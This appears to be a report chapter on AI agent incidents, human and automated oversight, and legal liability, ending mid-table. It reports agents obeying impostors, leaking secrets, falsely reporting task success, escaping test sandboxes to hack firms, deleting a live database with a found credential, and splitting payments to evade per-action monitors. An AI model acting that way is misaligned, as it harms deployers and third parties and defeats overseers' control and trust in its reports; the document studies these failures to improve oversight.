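Incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed, so researchers also try to provoke failures under observation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and asked twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Each could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own operating instructions. Each had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also message it.

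The study describes eleven cases, which include several kinds of failure:

- **Obeying the wrong person.** Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people impersonating an owner.
- **Revealing information.** Agents disclosed sensitive material to people who should not have had it.
- **Damaging or overloading systems.** Agents took destructive actions on their own machines, repeated actions in loops and used resources without limit.
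- **Spreading bad practices.** Agents passed unsafe practices on to other agents.
- **Reporting false success.** Agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email client. It could no longer handle email, and it had not reliably checked that the secret was gone.

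False reports of success matter most for auditability. If the water company's agent reports that it has cancelled a duplicate payment, the company needs to check the bank's record, because the agent's report is not evidence that it did so.

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which attempts to cause harm failed. In one, an agent refused to help forge an email.

One example from a small adversarial study is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The study cannot show how often the failure would happen in a business, because the researchers were trying to cause it and reported only representative cases. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful company would allow, with no restrictions on which tools they used. Ordinary controls such as separate permissions might therefore prevent some of the failures.

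The experiment is weaker evidence about agents that work alone for long periods, because people initiated most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Current models are more capable, so they could be better at spotting impostors but also do more damage if fooled. The study most clearly shows the difference between a displayed name and verified authority. If an agent cannot check who is giving it an order, better reasoning will only partly protect it from impostors.

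### What developers disclose about their products

A company choosing an agent usually can't learn about such failures from the developer's own tests. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, surveyed 30 agent products and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. It classed 13 of the products as highly autonomous, and only four of those had published safety evaluations of the agent itself.

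Evaluating the agent matters because tests of the underlying model do not cover the tools, memory and permissions that a product adds. A model that refuses to reveal a password in conversation might still copy it into a shared file when working as an agent.

Some developers may have run unpublished tests, and some have probably published more since the survey. But unless vendors share their results under contract, the water company's finance director cannot compare two products on safety, so she may choose on price.

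Even published tests can miss important behaviour in situations that the testers did not think to include. Anthropic tests its models before release and publishes long reports, but it acknowledged that this work had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Outside testing does not fully solve this problem, since an outside tester's misconfiguration led to the incidents.

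### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to report. Google learned of the Gemini incidents at the end of July and did not think they required public disclosure (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said "the model acted appropriately" (quoted in Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google reasoned that Gemini had stopped each time it identified a real company and had done no harm. But an incident that ends well can still reveal a dangerous fault, and this one had also affected other companies' tests.

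Reports also vary in detail. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's first statement "very brief and vague", though Meta promised a full account later. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling for federal disclosure obligations. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House declared incident reporting mandatory for AI companies in October, after Anthropic's disclosure about government systems. The White House statement named no penalties, according to Aydogan, so it is unclear how much more companies will report.

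The reports that do exist are hard to count. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI, and it has two entries for the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes an intrusion that did no damage, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to the other company's systems. A count of entries would therefore include this incident twice, with conflicting accounts of whether it did harm.

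A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of agents in use or the number of actions they take. Nobody knows either number for the economy as a whole, because companies run agents privately, one product can have thousands of copies, and vendors disagree about what counts as an agent.

The total number of runs is known for the security tests, but the results differ enormously. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, or about one for every six attempts. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and included unsuccessful actions in its count, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins, among all the runs that might have had access. Both organisations also switched off safeguards that normally come with released models. Neither rate is an estimate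 of how often a business's agent will fail.

A business can estimate how often its own agent makes mistakes. Suppose the water company's staff check 1,000 of the agent's actions, chosen at random, and find two mistakes. At 10,000 actions a day, that suggests about 20 mistakes a day, with a wide margin of error. A sample of that size would probably miss a mistake that happens once in 100,000 actions, such as deleting the billing database, so the company would also need to check the most dangerous actions separately.

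## Can people oversee agents that act faster than they can read?

The water company's agent takes about 10,000 actions a day, or one every nine seconds. If a person needed 30 seconds to check each one, a day's actions would take 83 hours to check, or more than ten full shifts. So the company has to choose which actions people will check, and whether they check them before, during or after the action.

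### Approval, live monitoring and later review

When an action needs approval, the agent's model produces a request as usual, but the surrounding software holds it and shows it to a person. The software uses the agent's credential only if that person approves the request. Approval can prevent harm completely, but the agent and everyone who depends on its work have to wait.

Under live monitoring, the software carries out the agent's requests immediately while a person or another program watches. The watcher can pause the agent, give it new instructions or cut off its access, but cannot prevent what it did before they noticed a problem. After its agents took unsanctioned actions in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests and added real-time monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the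 institute also tightened the agents' internet access, so it did not rely on someone noticing a problem in time.

In a later review, a person examines finished work, fixes mistakes and changes the agent's instructions or permissions to prevent repeats. The reviewer can be thorough because nobody is waiting, but any harm has already happened.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three oversight roles. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who monitors and steps in is "on the loop", and one who sets objectives and reviews overall results is "over the loop". A company can use all three with the same agent.

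Whether people should approve an agent's action beforehand, monitor it live or review it later depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action and how quickly it does harm. Later review is enough for a change to a company's stock table, as long as someone checks the new figure before maintenance planners rely on it. Live monitoring suits long jobs in which harm builds up. If an agent starts sending a supplier forty mistaken orders, stopping it after the third prevents most of the damage. Approval suits actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the only copy of the billing records. The company can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by asking its bank to hold each payment for a day.

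Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to approve each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million requests to use tools from agents running on the company's Claude models. Claude judged that only 0.8% of the requests were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the water company's agent would take about 80 irreversible actions a day, and approving them at five minutes each would take one person nearly seven hours. But almost half of the sample came from software engineering, where it is often easy to restore an earlier version. An agent that pays suppliers probably takes irreversible actions more often, so its operator might require approval only for large payments and new accounts.

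### How carefully people approve

Approval protects the company only if the approver refuses harmful requests. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask users to approve many of its commands. As *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

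Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the monitor would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with its own monitor, and the testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. The experiment is still strong evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command when it arrives among many routine ones.

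In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This does not prove they are careless, since most of the requests are probably safe. By comparison, they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a job. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, whereas a single command may mean little to someone who has not followed the previous steps.

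Many users also turn approval off. By Anthropic's count, 62% had at some point used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests already off. A water company could prevent its staff from turning approval off, but they might then approve requests without reading them.

### Automation bias

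Psychologists were studying this problem long before AI agents existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises several earlier studies. In a flight study from 1999, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. But people do not always defer to a machine. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool at first but later drifted back towards their old habits.

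The strength of automation bias depends on who is checking. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. A finance clerk who knows the company's suppliers might therefore do better than Anthropic's testers. But most of these experiments gave people advice on separate cases, whereas an agent's overseer faces a continuous stream of requests, so the more favourable results may not carry over.

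The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Awareness may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged output from an AI they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such people useful help.

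### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions and instead interrupt the agent when they see a problem. In Anthropic's February study, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

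Anthropic concludes that experienced users are still supervising, and that governments should not require people to approve every action. It argues that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters. Its evidence for the change in habits is good, but the study did not measure how many harmful actions users missed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The company also benefits commercially when customers let its agents run for longer.

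Interrupting is also easier for programmers than for many other overseers. A programmer can run the new code and see whether it works. A finance clerk watching the water company's agent at two in the morning would see a payment of a plausible amount to a familiar supplier, and might need to phone the supplier to learn that the bank details were false. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is often still at the keyboard when it ends, whereas few people could concentrate on an agent's log for a whole shift.

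*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that when agents outpace their overseers, evaluators also study the alerts and interfaces people use, to see whether those people can stay in control without becoming bottlenecks. At this speed, software has to decide which actions trigger an alert.

### Automated monitors and false alarms

An automated monitor is a program, often another AI model, that evaluates an agent's actions. It can check a request before the surrounding software carries it out, then block it or pass it to a person. Claude Code's monitor allows actions it classifies as safe. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software prompts the user to take over approvals.

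Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 5 of the water company's 10,000 daily actions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- It catches 0.80 × 5 = 4 harmful actions and misses one.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 9,995 ≈ 100 harmless actions.
- It therefore raises about 104 alarms, of which about 4 in 104, or one in 26, are real.
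- At five minutes each, reviewing the alarms takes 520 minutes, or nearly nine hours.

That is far less than 83 hours, but still more than one person's shift, and the alarms arrive every 14 minutes around the clock. Holding flagged actions until morning delays harmless work, but if the software lets them through, the reviewer may learn of a harmful payment only after the money has gone. A reviewer who has just dismissed 25 false alarms may also dismiss the real one. If she recognises only three of the four harmful actions that were flagged, the company stops three of the five that occurred.

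Developers can reduce the false alarms, but the monitor will then usually miss more harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a monitor in which a fast filter examines each action and a slower check reviews the ones it flags. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the slower check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The table applies these rates to the water company.

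| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, out of 5 | Alarms a day | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 4.0 | 104 | 8 hours 40 minutes |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 4.7 | 854 | 71 hours |
| Both stages together | 4.2 | 44 | 3 hours 40 minutes |

The two-stage monitor looks practical for one reviewer, but its error rates may not apply to invoices. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 of its own employees' coding actions, and misses on only 52 real cases. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. The same mistake at the water company would be treating the finance director's approval of one payment as approval of the next.

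There is some evidence that monitors reduce harm in real use. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users chose between the two, so the difference may partly reflect different people or tasks. Monitors also may not stay this effective. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

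### Harmless steps that add up to a breach

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a breach in which every step is permitted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads from a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Each step may be routine, but together they may leak confidential data. The water company's agent could split a £12,000 invoice into three payments of £4,000, each below its £5,000 limit. It could also update a supplier's bank details and then pay an invoice into the new account, which is what a fraudster would want.

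The paper proposes rules that judge a proposed step in the light of everything before it. Each rule takes four inputs: which agent is acting, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The rule returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the proposed step would violate it. Software then combines the numbers *p*₁ to *p*ₙ from all the rules into a single score:

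*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If one rule returns 0.1 and another 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on the score, the software may allow the step, ask a person or end the task. The formula treats the rules as independent, so if the same suspicious email triggers two rules, the score will overstate the risk.

Ordinary permissions are a simple version of such a rule, using only the agent's identity and the type of action. A rule about sequences needs more information but not necessarily much more computing. The software can keep a few running values, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, instead of rereading the whole history each time. The water company could record the total paid to each supplier in the past week and when each supplier's bank details last changed. One rule could then add up split payments, and another could hold any payment to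 a supplier whose bank details had changed within the week.

Some breaches can be detected only by rules that cover several agents. A bank may have to keep its advisory staff, who know about confidential deals, separate from its traders. If an advisory agent that has read about a deal delegates a task to a trading agent, each may act within its own permissions while together they breach that separation. A rule can detect this using the shared record.

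These rules can prevent a breach only if they run before the action. A company that uses another firm's agent may receive its logs but have no way to intercept its requests, so it could detect a breach only afterwards. The rules also catch only the sequences that somebody thought to include, and an agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the software that applies them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and two of its three authors have a company affiliation. It argues convincingly for examining sequences, but it does not show how many breaches such rules would catch.

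People also make better approval decisions when they can see the sequence of actions a request belongs to. A clerk who sees only "pay £4,000 to this supplier" has no reason to refuse. If the request also lists the two earlier payments for the same invoice, she can spot the problem within seconds.

### Whether models give any warning

Overseeing a model would be easier if it gave some sign before making a mistake. Two of the small models Ruddell tested gave none, but a third, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, produced a detectable signal in its internal activity 57 tokens (word pieces), or roughly 40 words, before it committed to a wrong answer. A model typically writes that much in about a second, which is enough time for software to react but not for a person.

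The signal also depended on the model's settings. Ruddell detected it 100% of the time when the model always chose the most probable next token, but only 34% of the time when it picked at random among likely tokens, as is common in practice. Adding the same instructions and checks improved one model's accuracy, made no difference to another's and reduced a third's. Ruddell provides his detector only on request, which makes these results harder to reproduce. The results are a reason to test each model for warning signs, but they don't establish whether today's much larger models produce any.

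A model can also warn people by stopping to ask a question. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. An agent also has no reason to ask when it is confident but wrong, for example about a supplier's bank details.

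### Is human oversight a formality?

Some critics argue that human oversight mostly gives organisations somebody to blame. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, warn that people who lack the authority or resources to supervise an agent become "moral crumple zones", held responsible for failures that others caused. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents were asked which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, and the question was far simpler than most business tasks. Passi and Singh add that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent when it is nearly always right.

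The way an organisation works can also make oversight a formality. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. Data protection and cyber security units could veto a project, but they usually became involved only at particular events, such as a new project or a new type of data, and generally did not continue their oversight after approval. Staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw supervising imperfect tools as a burden. The officials came from a course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they may not be typical even of German officials. But the pattern is plausible elsewhere, and a unit that reviews an agent only before launch cannot catch a harmful payment the agent makes six months later.

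Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using an agent should do much of the continuous oversight, with some central supervision. Those departments know what the work should look like, but they would need training and time.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it works when people have enough time, the right information and the power to refuse. Passi and Singh largely agree. They want overseers to know a system's limits, see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. One of their examples comes from a biology laboratory that was testing agents. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off, and its answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's automatic check. When the researchers reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to be near the average, to represent the whole group. They could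 catch the error because they had a record of the agent's work, understood the method and had time to look.

The laboratory's lead researcher also had a quick way to check a different task, in which an agent analysed how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If this doesn't happen, he can see at a glance that something has gone wrong, without reading the agent's log. The water company could similarly plot each supplier's weekly payments against the previous year's. Such graphs can miss some mistakes, however, and the fly graph could look normal even if every label were shifted by one video frame.

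The evidence supports the critics where people must approve a long series of small actions. It gives the defenders less direct support, because none of these studies randomly gave some overseers more time, information or authority and compared how much harm they caught. Despite its own experiment, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. An engineer who examines one important change a day may well do better than a tester facing a fiftieth routine request, but Anthropic did not test that.

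The water company could test its own arrangement by occasionally inserting a fake harmful payment that cannot take effect and recording whether the clerk refuses it, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. If she catches only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should send her fewer requests, show her more of the history behind each one, or stop counting her approval as a safeguard. It should also check what happens when she refuses, because if she has to explain every late payment to her manager, she will soon learn to approve the requests.

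## Who answers for the harm an agent causes?

If a harmful payment gets past the water company's checks, the agent cannot bear the loss because it owns nothing. Courts have to decide which of the people and companies involved should bear it, using rules that lawyers developed for human agents and ordinary products.

### Why software is a difficult kind of agent

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) analyses AI agents using economic theory about what goes wrong when a principal relies on an agent who knows more or has different aims. Kolt also draws on the common law of agency, the rules judges developed for people who act on someone else's behalf, but does not claim that these rules already apply to software.

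The principal usually knows less than the agent. An employer cannot be certain how capable a job candidate is and may struggle to tell later whether the employee worked well. The water company cannot know in advance how a general-purpose agent will handle an unusual invoice, and it may never learn that the agent could have bought a pump for less. Human agents have a legal duty to tell their principals important facts. That duty is hard to apply to a model because researchers cannot yet reliably determine what information a model has.

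An agent also has discretion. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open what to sell, to whom and how. A human agent would have to interpret it reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal meant.

It is also unclear whose interests an AI agent serves. The duty of loyalty forbids human agents from taking secret profits or using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's benefit. When Kolt wrote, there was only limited evidence that AI agents pursued interests of their own. But companies build agents to make money, and an agent might steer the water company towards suppliers that pay the software firm a commission.

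Kolt argues that employers' usual ways of managing people, through pay, monitoring and punishment, work poorly on software. An agent has no use for a bonus, and training it to value its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, such as being unable to interpret an unfamiliar invoice, which a bonus would not fix. Monitoring is expensive at the speed agents work, and it detects bad conduct without penalising it. Fines and disgrace deter people because people care about money and reputation, but an agent need not care about either. The company can shut an agent down, but this disrupts any work that depends on it and does not deter the next copy.

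Penalties therefore have to fall on the people and companies behind the agent. Kolt suggests dividing liability among them according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. But these criteria can conflict. A three-person firm that wrote a faulty tool may have been best placed to prevent the error, while the cloud provider has far more money.

### When an agent's act binds its deployer

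Under agency law, an agent's act binds the principal if the agent had actual authority, or if the principal led others to believe the agent had authority (apparent authority). Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot consent to the role. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, courts will probably reach a similar result by treating the system as the deployer's instrument, since the deployer configured it, gave it credentials and presented it as acting on the deployer's behalf.

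The extent of an agent's authority is harder to decide. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access but not to buy a sponsorship.

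The water company would have a similar problem if it told its agent to order nothing above £5,000 and the agent ordered an £8,000 pump. A supplier with no way of knowing about the limit could argue that the agent had apparent authority. The limit protects the company only if suppliers know about it or something outside the model enforces it.

Under agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt warns that applying this rule naively to AI agents would reward companies for controlling them less.

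Contract law requires an agreement, which judges usually infer from how each side's words and conduct would look to a reasonable observer. When two companies' agents settle a price on their own, no person has agreed to that price. Courts will probably enforce most such deals, because both companies chose to trade this way. Mistakes are harder, because the law may release a party from an error that the other side knew about, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts when programs made the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer had known when writing the program. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the developer of an AI agent may not know what prices it will accept.

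Most decided cases concern what chatbots told people. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone relies on, rather than on contract.

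German courts have since ruled similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against two doctors whose website chatbot had allegedly called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court held the doctors responsible and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, though it allowed an appeal. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction holding Google directly responsible for false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The courts agree that a company answers for its own chatbot, but none of these rulings comes from a country's highest court or involves an agent that moved money.

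A 2026 ruling does concern an agent's actions, and it protected the developer. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. On 4 August, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win, because the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the agent sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The ruling is preliminary and leaves open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). It may not extend to the water company's agent, which runs on a cloud provider's machines with nobody at a keyboard.

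### Negligence and foreseeable harm

A person is negligent if they owe a duty of care, fail to take reasonable care and so cause a foreseeable kind of harm. Yao explains that agents make foreseeability harder to establish, because a developer cannot predict which error a model will make in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict which series of steps an agent will choose.

Courts could ask instead whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers should now expect agents to exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions, because agents have already done so in published incidents. This seems right, and each new incident strengthens the argument.

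An incident in April 2026 shows why blame can still be hard to divide. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent ran into a credential problem, found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and nearby backups. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS recovered its data from the cloud provider's disaster backups (Wilk Auslander, *AI and the Law Series overview*).

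The agent broke written safety rules, which suggests a fault in the model or in Cursor's software. PocketOS had left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation before deleting the data. Any of these companies could probably have prevented the loss, and a court that found all of them careless would have to decide how much each should pay.

Yao proposes using the agent's log to find the point where the agent left the authorised task. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, Yao would ask who controlled how the work was done, as courts do with independent contractors. If the agent drifted away from anything the user had approved, Yao compares it to an employee on a private errand, for which an employer is often not liable. In that case, Yao turns to the maker's strict liability. The comparison is useful, but it could favour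 deployers that give agents broad permissions and vague instructions, and they should not escape liability just because an agent left its task.

Legislators have started to address liability for harm caused by AI. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of fault. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers based on their relative fault, but only in certain discrimination cases.

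Percentages of fault may be less objective than they look. In some US states, a victim who is more than half to blame recovers no damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in those states were less likely to put a victim's share above half. Jurors may be adjusting the numbers to reach an outcome they think is fair, but juries in different states also hear different cases, which could explain the difference.

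Regulators can act without a private lawsuit. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled its case against Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that staff had wrongly accused customers after false matches, and that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to test the technology or train its staff. The settlement banned the chain for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. No court ruled on the allegations, but the FTC expected a company to check a tool before relying on it.

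FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took a similar position on agents in September 2026. According to Brinsa, he objected to treating them as independent actors and argued that when AI companies claimed to have lost control of a system, the records later showed it doing what it had been told. The PocketOS agent is a counterexample because it broke the rules it had been given. But Ferguson's conclusion does not depend on agents always obeying, because companies still choose what an agent can access. His remarks are not law, and in a 2024 dissent he argued that developers should not be liable merely because customers could use their products to deceive people.

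In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. If an agent still makes one harmful error in a million actions after everyone has taken all reasonable precautions, the victim of that error would have no claim in negligence.

### Product liability and defects

Product liability generally makes the maker of a defective product pay for the damage it causes, often without proof that the maker was careless. This rule is difficult to apply to agents because courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product or a service, and because a defect is hard to define in something that behaves differently from one run to the next. An agent that pays one invoice in 10,000 wrongly may make fewer mistakes than the clerk it replaced, and the permissions its deployer gave it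 may have turned a small error into a large one.

US courts are starting to allow claims that an AI product's design caused harm. In May 2025, a federal court let such claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning to developers, but the court decided only that the claims could go forward. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would apply product liability to AI developers nationwide, and to deployers in some circumstances, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

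Some scholars propose taking away profits instead. Shapira and colleagues describe the doctrine of unjust enrichment, under which a court could make a developer give up money it earned unfairly at others' expense. The doctrine might apply to a developer that saved money by skipping safety work, but the profit from one missing safeguard would be difficult to calculate.

### The EU's rules in December 2026

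The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after deployment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that if a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. This presumption helps people who cannot examine an agent themselves.

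But the Directive would not help the water company recover a wrong payment. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. A household that lost its water could not claim for inconvenience alone. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so most negligence claims still depend on national law.

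The EU's AI Act regulates conduct but does not itself entitle victims to compensation. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, including AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity. If the water company operated in the EU, an agent that controlled the chlorine dose in drinking water would probably be high-risk, while one that only paid invoices probably would not.

| Duty for high-risk systems | Provider | Deployer |
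|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Monitoring after launch | Track performance and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and suspend use if a serious one appears |

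A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review notes that these systems include AI used in critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start in 2028. The law firm Cobalt points out that the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, still began on 2 August 2026.

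In December 2026 the Act does not yet require a deployer to keep an agent's logs or assign someone to oversee it. A company that waits until the deadline may have trouble defending against a negligence claim before then, because a court could treat logging and oversight as ordinary care.

### Who should pay to prevent a wrong payment?

Negligence law has a test for whether someone should have taken a precaution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives it as *P* × *L* > *B*, where *P* is the probability of harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *B* is the burden of preventing it, though the paper notes that scholars dispute this definition. When a precaution only reduces the risk, the test should compare its burden with the reduction in expected loss.

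Suppose wrong payments cost the water company an average of £10,000 a year. A payment cap would cost the company £3,000 a year, mostly in staff time for handling larger payments, and would halve the loss. The software firm could also halve it by making the agent verify new bank details. This fix would cost the firm £400,000 a year but would serve 1,000 deployers with the same problem, or £400 each. If each precaution halves whatever loss the other leaves, the annual costs per deployer are:

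| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
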